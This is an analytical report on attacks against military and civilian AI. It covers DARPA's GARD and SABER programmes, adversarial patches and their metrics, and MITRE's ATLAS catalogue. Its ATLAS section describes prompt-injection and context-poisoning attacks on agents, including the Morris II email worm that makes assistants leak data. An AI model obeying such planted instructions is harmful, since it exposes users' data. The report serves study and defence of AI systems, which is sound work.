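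The first phase covered single sensors, the second added several sensors of one type, and the third combined different types, such as video with sound. Attacks grew stronger with each phase, and each phase included at least one test in the physical world. But DARPA treated the programme as basic research. It excluded military systems and datasets, and told the teams to use only attacks that other researchers had already published.

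DARPA judged defences mainly by two figures, the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD):

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

N is the model's normal accuracy. P is its accuracy under attack with no defence, B with an existing defence, and M with the new one. Suppose a model scores 90% normally, 10% under attack, 30% with the old defence and 50% with the new one. The new defence recovers 40 of the 80 percentage points lost to the attack, so its DFOM is 0.5. The old defence recovers only 20, so the new one's DIBD is 2. GARD's targets for these measures rose steeply.

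| Targets (DFOM / DIBD) | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.7 / 10 | 0.95 / 100 |

A defence can hardly recover more than 100% of the lost accuracy, so a DIBD of 100 is possible only if the existing defence recovers less than 1%. DARPA evidently thought the existing defences for sound and video were close to worthless. Neither formula counts the accuracy a model loses from having a defence when nobody is attacking, and this loss turned out to be a large part of the problem.

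Siegelmann left before the research began, and Bruce Draper, a computer-vision professor from Colorado State University, took over. Draper put the number of partners at about 15 in *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast episode. Universities developed most of the algorithms. Intel led a team with Georgia Tech that looked for coherence across space, time and meaning. For example, a car should not turn into a bus between two frames of a video, so a sudden change of label may be a sign of an attack. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built the public tools.

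### Adversarial training

The leading defence in 2019 was adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model throughout its training and teach it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Mathematically, this is a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As in the fast gradient sign method, x is the input, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and J the cost. E is the average over the training examples. The attacker's change, δ, can alter each number in the input by at most ε. The inner part of the formula finds the most damaging change within that limit, and the outer part adjusts the weights so that even this change does little damage.

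Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent. They take a small step with the fast gradient sign method, recompute the gradient at the new point and step again, trimming any change that exceeds the limit. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses typical test settings, with 100 steps of 2/255 each and a limit of 8/255, where 1/255 is the smallest possible brightness change in an ordinary image.

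The linear classifier with weights (2, −3, 1) shows what adversarial training does. It gave the vehicle (1, 0.5, 0.2) a score of 0.7, and any aimed step above about 0.117 flipped the label. A classifier that uses only the first feature, with a weight of 1, gives the same vehicle a score of 1.0. An aimed step of 0.15 lowers that to 0.85, and flipping the label now takes a step of more than 1. Adversarial training pushes a model towards weights like these because an attacker can exploit every feature the model relies on. But the new classifier ignores two features, so it will make mistakes on ordinary examples where those features would have given the right answer.

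DARPA saw promise in adversarial training because it should work against any method of finding changes within the limit. But it was slow, since every training step includes an attack, and it protected only against the type of change used in training. A model that withstands faint changes to every pixel may still fail against a patch, which changes a few pixels a lot.

### Certified defences

Adversarial training comes without a proof, so a better attack may always turn up. A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed in 2019. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and takes the most common label. If that label wins with probability p, no change shorter than R can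 overturn it, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The proof works because a small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most copies that were likely before the change are still likely after it. In practice the defender estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

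The guarantee covers very little that matters in counter-AI warfare. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, noise of 0.5 and a label that wins 99% of the time, R is about 1.16. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so a change of that length, spread evenly, moves each one by 0.003, or less than one brightness step. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, and the length of that change is √3, or about 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. A printed patch covers hundreds or thousands of pixels. Researchers have developed separate certified defences for patches.

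GARD paid for much of this mathematics. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) extends the guarantee from a model's label to its confidence, and *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021) adds the noise to the network's internal representation instead of the image. *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) studies what guarantees are possible for one family of models. The theory still fell short of DARPA's hopes. Draper told the Open Source Initiative that practice was ahead of theory and that there was "still a long way to go".

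### Why published defences failed

Without a proof, a defence has been shown to work only against the attacks its designers tried, and designers have an incentive to stop testing early. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, with Athalye, they examined nine new defences and broke six completely and one partly.

Most of those nine defences hid the gradient from the attacker but left the weakness in place. Suppose a defender rounds off every pixel value before the model receives it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually makes no difference to the output, so the gradient is zero. The standard attack relies on the gradient, so it fails, and the defence scores very well. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding, or design the attack on a stand-in model, and many of the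 old adversarial examples still work.

An attack designed around a particular defence in this way is called adaptive. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey written for defenders, calls tests without adaptive attackers "of very limited utility". According to DARPA (2021), researchers often believed that a defence would stop a wide range of attacks, then found that a minor variation defeated it. Google Research therefore contributed "test dummies" to the programme, which are defences known to be broken that researchers can use to practise finding faults.

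Adaptive attacks take time and skill, so researchers also wanted a standard test. The usual one is AutoAttack, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes as four attacks run together. Three use gradients in different ways. The fourth, Square Attack, uses none, so it helps catch defences that only hide their gradients. RobustBench, a public ranking of defended models, scores them with AutoAttack, but its maintainers still invite adaptive attacks because designers could tune a defence to the standard test.

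### One evaluation from model to score

GARD's testbed is called Armory. A tester writes a configuration file that specifies a model, a dataset, an attack and, optionally, a defence. Armory loads them into a container, a self-contained software environment that behaves the same way on different computers, then runs the attack and saves the scores. The attacks and defences share the format of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a code library that IBM started before GARD, so a tester can swap one attack for another by editing the file.

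One of the test scenarios resembles RAND's problem. A detector must find objects in overhead views of a simulated city, and each image contains a green panel where the attack can display any pattern. According to Armory's *Scenarios*, the dataset also records the lighting so that the software can make the pattern look roughly as it would if printed. The attack computes how each part of the pattern affects the detector's errors and adjusts the pattern up to 1,000 times. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives the results for 20 development images.

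| Measure | No patch | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Real objects correctly detected | 68% | 19% |
| Real objects missed | 29% | 80% |
| False detections per image | 3.1 | 56.1 |

The patch hid most of the real objects and filled the image with decoys. RAND's digital patches were also very effective but then failed in the desert, so these figures are more useful for assessing the detector than for predicting what would happen with a real drone.

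The next step is to add a defence. Armory's baseline defence is JPEG compression, which is meant to remove the attack by discarding fine detail. Against a weaker patch attack, compression lowered precision from 0.43 to 0.40. It also lowered precision on clean images from 0.65 to 0.59. If compression were a new GARD defence, its DFOM would be (0.40 − 0.43) / (0.65 − 0.43), or about −0.14.

Armory gives no score for the stronger attack in the table when the detector uses only a camera and the defence is JPEG compression. That attack needs a gradient, which Armory's version of JPEG compression does not fully provide. If testers had run the attack anyway, it could have failed for that reason, and they could have mistaken the failure for a strong defence.

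Adding a depth sensor helped only somewhat, which is relevant to RAND's trust in sensor fusion. The attack could alter both the colour image and the depth readings, and it reduced precision from 0.66 to 0.14. That is better than the 0.05 without a depth sensor, but still too low to be useful to an analyst.

The programme also offered the APRICOT dataset, which contains 1,011 photographs of 60 real printed patches, according to *Segment and Complete* (2021). That paper uses the photographs to test a defence that finds and removes patches. *APRICOT* (2019) similarly trained patch detectors on ordinary photographs with patches pasted in digitally, and found that harmless objects sometimes confused them. An attacker cannot adapt the patches in fixed photographs to a new defence, so MITRE and others made a successor, Dynamic APRICOT, with green panels in place of printed patches. In Armory's *Dapricot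 Baseline Evaluation*, the strongest attack made a detector report the attacker's chosen object 99% of the time, with or without JPEG compression.

### GARD's results and the state of robust accuracy

Other published Armory results are similar. In Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* (2021), which uses real overhead images, a patch reduced a detector's precision from 0.284 to 0.076, and compression raised it only to 0.092. The accuracy of a classifier of overhead scenes fell from 93% to 6% when Armory added a single faint pattern to its images. In Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, a patch cut a pedestrian tracker's overall score from 0.55 to 0.32. Nearly all of the drop came from the tracker making far fewer correct detections, as it linked its sightings of the same person almost as well as before.

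These baselines, which GARD's teams were supposed to beat, show how hard the problem was, not how well the programme solved it. DARPA's public page for the programme, *GARD*, lists the tools but no scores against the final targets. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said in 2024 that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses", but the best defences were still well short of a DFOM of 0.95.

RobustBench is the best public measure of robustness. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in its ranking with ordinary models. The table gives the most robust model for each of three benchmarks. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

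| Benchmark and attack limit | Accuracy under attack | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

This is progress, since the best CIFAR-10 model is more accurate under a strong attack than RAND's small classifier was with no attack (73%). But if the best ordinary model scores about zero under attack, a fair assumption for attacks of this kind, the DFOM is 0.76 on CIFAR-10 and 0.68 on ImageNet, so only the CIFAR-10 score meets DARPA's target of more than 0.7 by the end of the second phase. The newest model on the ranking dates from 2024, so either progress has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting models.

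The robust ImageNet model is also much less accurate on unaltered photographs. It mislabels 21% of them, more than twice the error rate of the best ordinary model. Some of that gap comes from differences in network design. Bunzel found that robust ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary models of the same design, and 17.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model.

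Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how often the enemy attacks. Suppose a share a of the inputs is under attack and the ordinary model gets all of those wrong. On the ImageNet figures, the robust model is more accurate overall if

62.1a + 78.8(1 − a) > 91.0(1 − a)

which is true when a is above about 16%. For CIFAR-10 the threshold is about 7%. An army that expects few attacks would label more images correctly with the undefended model. This treats all mistakes as equal, however, and an enemy will choose to attack the images that matter most, so a commander might sensibly accept the robust model well below the threshold.

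### Handover to the Pentagon

DARPA funds a subject for a few years and then moves on. In March 2024 Turek announced that DARPA had passed some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the Pentagon had set up in 2022 to speed its adoption of AI. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025.

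The tools went into the CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a collection of software for testing military AI. IBM adapted part of ART into a library named HEART, which emphasises drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, a presenter's summary. HEART offers guides for testers, a simple interface for people who write little code, and a selection of ART's attacks. DARPA and JATIC both funded a successor to Armory. Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library* describes plans to archive the original testbed in 2024 and make its methods available to general users.

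GARD mainly left behind a way to measure weaknesses. Before paying for a supplier's detector, a military buyer can now ask how much its performance drops under a standard attack. HEART's public introduction does not name any weapon or surveillance system tested with HEART, so its effect on fielded systems is hard to judge.

### The case for openness

DARPA gave all this away because Draper took cryptography as his model. Researchers in that field publish their ciphers and invite others to break them. He told DARPA that "letting people take a run at things" improves the technology. A cipher that has survived years of public attack deserves more trust than one that only its inventor has tested, and the long record of broken defences suggests the same is true of machine-learning defences.

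Draper also had a strategic reason for making the defences public. In the Open Source Initiative interview, he imagined a city full of self-driving cars, where an enemy could cause crashes everywhere without attacking a military system. Secret defences would not protect those cars. Software also crosses borders, so safe American code is of limited use if it has to work with vulnerable code from Canada. Draper did not expect any defence to stay perfect forever, so he wanted developers to share one toolkit through which a repair could spread quickly.

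One objection is that an open library of attacks also helps opponents. LF AI, the foundation that now hosts ART, lists 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules. The code's page, Trusted-AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, advertises it for "Red and Blue Teams", meaning attackers and defenders. An enemy could use it to design a patch on public models and hope that it also works against a secret one.

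GARD's rule against inventing new attacks addresses much of this concern, since a capable state could rebuild published methods from the papers. But DARPA also wanted the testbed team to adapt published attacks to physical and black-box conditions where necessary, work that a less capable opponent would otherwise have to do itself.

The comparison with cryptography is weakest when it comes to repairs. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, because its security depends on a secret key, and a longer key makes an attacker's job harder by a known amount. Draper acknowledged that machine learning has nothing equivalent. Users can usually switch to a stronger cipher after someone publishes a way to break theirs. Published methods for fooling image classifiers are harder to counter, and even the best defended ImageNet model still misclassifies more than a third of the altered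 pictures. Attackers may therefore benefit from a published method for years before defenders can counter it effectively.

I think it is still better to publish general methods, because civilian developers need them and secrecy would not keep them from a serious enemy for long.

The case for publishing flaws is much weaker when they belong to a particular military model, because publication would help the enemy immediately and few outsiders could help fix them. GARD avoided that problem by excluding military systems. When Draper presented the tools in early 2022, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* mentioned that a related programme would deal with the military more specifically. DARPA has since taken up that work in its SABER programme, and much of it is not public.

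## MITRE ATLAS: a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems

GARD's tools measure how much damage an attack does, but testers first have to know which attacks to try. The best-known public list is ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. It is published by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government and also worked on GARD. MITRE (2023) describes ATLAS as a "living knowledge base" of attackers' methods. It draws on real attacks and on demonstrations by red teams, which attack their own side's systems to find weaknesses.

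### From threat matrix to ATLAS

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue covers what intruders do inside ordinary computer networks. It gives security staff a shared vocabulary, and Liaghati and Baker (2024) note that the FBI and other American agencies use it in their warnings about hackers. In October 2020, MITRE, Microsoft and 11 other organisations published a counterpart for machine learning, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. Microsoft (2020) reported that attacks on commercial machine-learning systems had risen notably over the previous four years, and complained that many businesses had not examined the security of their own.

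MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in June 2021. The table combines counts from MITRE (2021), MITRE's *Updates* (2025), CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* and EC-Council, a training company.

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | – | 13 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| May 2026 | 16 | 101 | about 70 | 35 | 57 |

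By August 2026 the number of sub-techniques had reached 77, according to Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*

MITRE added 20 case studies in the four years to September 2025 and 24 more in the next eight months. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a move to monthly releases, an easier way to submit material, and help from 16 companies, many of them banks and security firms. Any of these changes would have raised the count even if attackers had done nothing new, so the increase doesn't show that attacks became more common at the same rate.

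### How the catalogue works

A tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting into a network. A technique is a way of achieving that goal, and some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. Fourteen of the 16 tactics in ATLAS come from ATT&CK, because an intruder moving through a network towards an AI system behaves much like any other intruder.

The other two are specific to AI. "AI Model Access" covers how much of the model an attacker can reach, from sending it queries to holding its weights, roughly the range from black-box to white-box attacks. "AI Attack Staging" covers preparation, such as computing adversarial examples or building a backdoor. RAND's black-box attack on a small image classifier would fall under at least two of the techniques MITRE (2026) lists, "Create Proxy AI Model" (training a stand-in) and "Evade AI Model".

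Mitigations are general kinds of defence, such as logging the queries a model receives or recording where its training data came from. Being listed does not mean that a defence works well against an adaptive attacker.

Since September 2025, MITRE has also graded the evidence for each technique. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "demonstrated" that it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" that an attacker has used it in a real incident. This helps with RAND's complaint that academic papers make attacks look more dangerous than they are. But each grade applies to a technique in general, so one successful fraud against a face-recognition system qualifies evasion as "realized" even though it doesn't show that anyone can hide a truck from a surveillance aircraft.

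### A tax fraud in four steps

Case studies connect the techniques to actual events. Liaghati and Baker summarise one in which two people in China deceived a face-recognition system that controlled access to a local government's tax system.

1. They modified a cheap mobile phone so that it could present a prepared video as if it came from the camera.
2. They bought photographs of real people on the black market and turned them into crude videos, in which the heads turned and the eyes and mouths opened and closed.
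3. They used the videos and the victims' personal details to register accounts, and the face-recognition system accepted them.
4. Through a shell company, they used the accounts to send false invoices. MITRE puts the theft from the Shanghai tax authority at $77 million.

In ATLAS's terms, the first two steps are resource development, the third evades the model and the fourth is the impact. Like the Marines with their cardboard box, the fraudsters apparently did not need to compute gradients. The fraud may not have been counter-AI in the narrow sense, since the same video might also have fooled a clerk.

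Laying out the steps of an attack shows a defender several places to intervene. The tax authority could have checked that the video came from a live camera or looked harder at invoices from a new company, neither of which requires a more robust neural network.

Another case study is closer to the laboratory attacks. In 2020, Microsoft's red team attacked an internal model that the company was using to allocate cloud-computing resources automatically. According to CyberDefenders, the team queried the model enough to build a working copy (extraction), then found inputs that the copy mishandled and used them to make the original approve requests it should have refused (a transfer attack).

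### Language models and agents

Most of the recent additions to ATLAS concern language models and agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending email or running code. One case study from 2024 covers Morris II, a worm that researchers built as a demonstration. The worm spreads through emails containing a hidden instruction. An AI email assistant that processes such an email leaks personal data and copies the instruction into its automatic replies, which pass it to other people's assistants.

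In 2025 MITRE added its first 14 techniques and sub-techniques for attacking AI agents, with help from the security company Zenity. In "context poisoning", an attacker plants material in an agent's memory or in a conversation that can influence what the agent does later. Another technique makes the agent use its own tools to send out confidential data. A new kind of prompt injection takes effect only when a trigger occurs, similar to a backdoor.

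Cunningham and Dotter report that the phase of work that ended in April 2026 added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS. MITRE also began publishing rapid investigations. In February 2026 it examined OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. MITRE (2026) mapped the attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on, since blocking one could stop several attacks at once.

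For armed forces, these additions are most relevant to staff software that summarises reports or recommends actions. They have little bearing on whether a painted pattern can fool a drone's camera.

### Why a patch does not close an entry

MITRE also runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list for the US government's cybersecurity agency. A CVE entry describes a publicly known flaw in a particular product. A third list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), covers the types of mistake that lead to such flaws.

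| List | What an entry describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A flaw in a particular product | Ray, a program for running AI workloads, accepts jobs without checking who sent them |
| CWE | A type of mistake in building software | Failing to check what a generative model produces |
| ATLAS | A method of attack | Poisoning training data |

A user can stop worrying about a CVE entry after installing the update that fixes the flaw, but an ATLAS technique applies to any model with the relevant weakness, including future models. Retraining a detector may defeat one adversarial patch, but an attacker can compute another against the retrained detector, as the ARMOR researchers did. NIST (2026) has announced a mathematical proof, using the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI.

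The Ray flaw also appears in ATLAS, in a case study named ShadowRay. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, explain that security scans left it out because of a dispute over whether the missing check was a flaw or a feature. Over seven months, attackers used it to steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines, at an estimated cost of almost $1 billion. ShadowRay is ordinary hacking by this report's definition because nobody deceived a model, so ATLAS covers more than counter-AI attacks.

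Disputes like the one over Ray are likely to recur. When a classifier mislabels an adversarial example, its code is running as its developers wrote it, so it is hard to identify a faulty line or a fix. Liaghati and Baker report that MITRE is working with the CVE list's board to clarify which AI weaknesses belong on it.

### Who can see an incident report

In October 2024, MITRE opened a second channel for victims who are unwilling to disclose an incident publicly, as published case studies require. Anyone can report an attack or accident involving an AI system through a public website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised reports from others (MITRE, 2024). MITRE keeps the submissions in a protected database under a data-sharing agreement. The public cannot see the reports, but MITRE can use the combined data to describe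 trends.

MITRE runs a similar arrangement for aviation safety, and access to other members' data gives companies a reason to take part. But the scheme is voluntary, and a purely voluntary scheme will probably miss the incidents that embarrass a company most. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and treats mandatory thresholds, voluntary channels and the reporting of near misses as separate design choices.

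### How the US military uses ATLAS

The Pentagon's guide to cybersecurity for AI systems (DoD, 2025) "heavily relies on ATLAS" to describe how an enemy might attack them. Its tables match threats at each stage of a system's life, from design to monitoring, with security controls from the standard list for national security systems. Those responsible for a system choose suitable controls and document any departures, and a senior official decides whether to authorise its use. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method at MITRE that combines ATLAS with NIST's standards.

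The guide uses ATLAS as a checklist for defenders. It offers advice and best practice, which Pentagon organisations may adjust. It does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, though it encourages their owners to use it when they update them. A programme office could follow every step and still field a detector that a well-made patch would fool, because choosing controls does not measure how robust the detector is.

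ATLAS also has a role among allies. MITRE started an exploratory team on AI threats at NATO in March 2023, and a NATO task group followed in May 2024. The task group's aims include sharing intelligence about threats and vulnerabilities and developing red-team exercises.

### What the catalogue misses

For a study of counter-AI, the largest gap in ATLAS is information on the weaknesses of fielded military systems. An army that found a pattern its own targeting software could not recognise would have good reason to classify the discovery, and more reason still to keep it from MITRE if the pattern worked against an enemy's software. The case studies that MITRE promotes come from tax offices, chatbots and cloud computing, where victims and researchers are freer to talk.

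The catalogue also omits attacks that nobody notices. The tax fraud left false invoices behind, but a hidden vehicle leaves no such trace. The catalogue is therefore less likely to include a successfully hidden vehicle than a decoy that someone eventually walks up to. For both reasons, the lack of a "realized" grade is weak evidence that nobody has used a technique in war.

### Whether it helps attackers

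Attackers can read a public catalogue of attacks too, and EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* says that "offensive practitioners" can use it to understand how the techniques work. MITRE has also released add-ons that let its attack-simulation software, Caldera, carry out some of the techniques. Cunningham and Dotter describe further code, planned for public release, that simulates prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot.

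The usual defence of publishing these methods, as with GARD's tools, is that attackers can already find them. CyberDefenders notes that every ATLAS technique is based on published research or a documented incident. Defenders also have to prepare for many attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works. Microsoft argued that the original matrix would let security teams rehearse the attacks on their own systems and "validate the monitoring strategies" they relied on.

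This argument is convincing for the descriptions and somewhat less so for the code, which could save an unskilled criminal some work but would save a capable army very little. To fool a particular enemy system, an army needs to know the system's model, its sensors and, as RAND's desert trial showed, how high it flies. ATLAS contains none of this information, so a government can fully support the catalogue while keeping secret every flaw it has found in a rival's targeting software.

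## DARPA's SABER programme and American interest in attacking military AI

In March 2025, DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to build a team that can attack military AI systems in conditions close to those of war. Finding the flaws in a particular system requires such attacks, and the Pentagon had no team equipped to carry them out. Unlike GARD, which developed defences in public and kept away from military systems, SABER develops attacks, tries them on military vehicles and drones, and does part of its work in secret.

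### The gap between the laboratory and the field

Most published attacks gave the attacker two advantages that an enemy would rarely have. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), described these as complete control over the model's input and unrestricted access to its weights, and treated the published success rates as an upper bound. It was an open question whether attacks would come close to that bound in the field, where the light, weather, distance and viewing angle keep changing.

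On its public page for the SABER programme, DARPA states that such attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". RAND and Du's team had already tested printed patches outdoors, but neither attacked a working military system. They filmed a Jeep and some ordinary cars, and chose the detectors themselves.

AI testing was also well behind ordinary cybersecurity testing. The Pentagon tests the cybersecurity of a new system in six phases, and in the last one a red team attacks it as an enemy would. AI testing had only three phases, which went no further than considering requirements and looking for flaws in isolated components, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to possible bidders. The presentation adds that the Pentagon had no testing ground for this work and no guidelines for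 certifying a team to do it. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, also wrote the 2022 briefing on the resilience of AI systems.

### More targets than the model

In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that people had "overly focused on the model". A drone's detector depends on a long chain of other equipment. Sensors send images to a data store, engineers select some of them and train a model, and other software installs the model on the drone to process live video. Bastian's presentation marks eight ways to interfere with such a chain, and the table groups them by where in the chain they occur.

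| Part of the system | What an enemy could do there |
|---|---|
| The surroundings | Stage scenes that will end up in the training data, or put out an adversarial patch or backdoor trigger |
| The sensors | Manipulate them directly |
| The link from sensors to data store | Corrupt the data on its way |
| The data store | Break in and poison the data |
| The model | Alter it, or probe it to learn its details or training data |
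| The live feed to the model | Degrade it |

DARPA wants the red team to combine these into what it calls an AI kill chain, a sequence of steps that ends with the AI making a mistake. For example, hackers might copy a model's weights from a vehicle's computer. Their colleagues could then use the weights to compute a patch and print it on material that doesn't glare in the sun. Stealing the weights turns a black-box problem into a white-box one, which could help an attacker more against a military model than it did in RAND's experiment with tiny photographs.

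In another DARPA example, an intruder poisons the images that engineers use to retrain a navigation model. The model then does badly in one kind of terrain but still performs well on the test range, so its owners may use it in combat believing that it works.

SABER covers only attacks that work through the AI. It allows changing a model's weights so that a vehicle steers badly, but not taking over the steering directly. This scope is somewhat wider than the narrow meaning of counter-AI because it includes electronic interference with a sensor that might also mislead a human viewer.

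The rules also exclude using AI for ordinary hacking. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) draws on documents to report that the Army is separately planning autonomous agents that would hack American adversaries.

SABER covers only discriminative models, which interpret data, for example by labelling what a camera records. DARPA chose them because it expected near-term military systems to use them widely. Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming language models but was not paying attention to older kinds of machine learning on the battlefield. The choice is reasonable for drones and vehicles, but it means SABER will reveal little about the language models that now help military staffs.

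### Two exercises in 24 months

SABER has three groups of participants. Companies develop the attack tools, and one of them combines the tools into a single toolkit. A government team plans and carries out the attacks. The developers of the vehicles and drones lend their systems and run them during the tests.

The programme lasts 24 months. It starts with four months of preparation, followed by two nine-month exercises and two months for writing up.

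| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Months of the programme | 5–13 | 14–22 |
| System under attack | Self-driving ground vehicle | Helicopter-type drones |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras and thermal imaging |
| Red team's aim | Reduce the vehicle's average speed | Reduce the share of missions that succeed |

Each exercise consists of four week-long experiments, held in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, which provides a baseline for the other three.

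DARPA rules out giving the red team database passwords, sensor backdoors or the model's weights before an attack. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), which answers bidders' questions, later qualified this by stating that the programme would experiment with every level of access from white-box to hidden-box. The white-box runs, which give the red team full access, presumably serve as a comparison to measure how much an enemy would gain from spying.

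The answers set other realistic conditions for the red team, which has to consider several sensors at once. DARPA will also test how easily the other side notices an attack. It did not guarantee bidders who wanted to poison data that the vehicle's developers would train on it. A person supervises each system, and that person's decisions will partly determine how effective the red team is.

Other conditions favour the attackers. They return to the same type of system three times after the baseline and can improve their methods between visits, and DARPA gives them some general information about it beforehand. An enemy might have only one chance, although it could study a captured vehicle for years.

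The goals differ from RAND's goal of hiding something. An attacker could slow a ground vehicle by making it detect an obstacle that isn't there, or by making its software too uncertain about the terrain to keep up speed. RAND's patches were better at producing false detections than at hiding anything, so the first exercise might go better for the attackers than RAND's field trial did.

The drone exercise tests the AI as a way to overcome jamming. Developers are giving drones more autonomy so that they can finish a mission after an enemy has jammed the radio link to the pilot. The enemy would then try to deceive the software that takes over. If that proves easy, the added autonomy will have given the drone a new weakness.

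### How DARPA scores the attackers

The programme's measure is the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric (ARTE):

ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle that usually averages 20 km/h manages only 12 km/h under attack, P is 0.6. T is the time it takes to generate and deliver the attack, and C is the cost. DARPA rescales both to lie between 0 and 1, using a procedure it will decide on after the baseline experiment. The weights θP, θT and θC express how much each of the three matters and add up to 1.

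An attack scores higher if it does more damage, takes less time or costs less. Scores start at 1, for a useless attack that takes the maximum time and money, and have no upper limit.

With equal weights of one third, an attack with P = 0.6, T = 0.5 and C = 0.4 gives

ARTE = 1 / ((0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4) / 3) = 1 / 0.5 = 2.0

DARPA expects the score to exceed the baseline by 10%, then 20%, then 40% over the following three experiments. If time and cost stay the same, the damage has to increase to reach those scores.

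| Experiment | ARTE | Highest P that meets the target | Speed of the example vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 (baseline) | 2.0 | 0.60 | 12 km/h |
| Month 3 | 2.2 | 0.46 | 9.3 km/h |
| Month 6 | 2.4 | 0.35 | 7.0 km/h |
| Month 9 | 2.8 | 0.17 | 3.4 km/h |

For the last row, the three terms have to add up to 3 / 2.8, or about 1.07. Time and cost account for 0.9 of that, which leaves 0.17 for P. A 40% improvement in the score therefore means bringing the vehicle almost to a halt.

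But the red team could also reach 2.8 without doing any more damage, by cutting both time and cost by about 48% while the vehicle kept driving at 12 km/h. DARPA allows this deliberately because it wants a range of options, and a cheap attack that an army can repeat may be worth more than a devastating one that takes months to prepare. However, this makes the headline score hard to interpret unless DARPA reports the three terms separately.

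Equal weights would also reward doing nothing. Doing nothing causes no damage, takes no time and costs nothing, so P is 1, T and C are 0, and the score is 3.0, which beats the final target. DARPA can avoid this by giving damage most of the weight. If θP is 0.8 and the other two weights are 0.1 each, doing nothing scores 1.25 and the example attack scores about 1.75. The call for proposals doesn't set the weights and allows them to change between the two exercises.

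Bastian's presentation describes 1/ARTE as a proxy for the security risk of using a system. But 1/ARTE falls as attacks become cheaper and more damaging, so a lower value would mean a higher risk. A commander would learn more from P, though even P will be uncertain after a week of testing. If a drone completes 12 of 20 missions under attack, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

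### Contracts, and no public results yet

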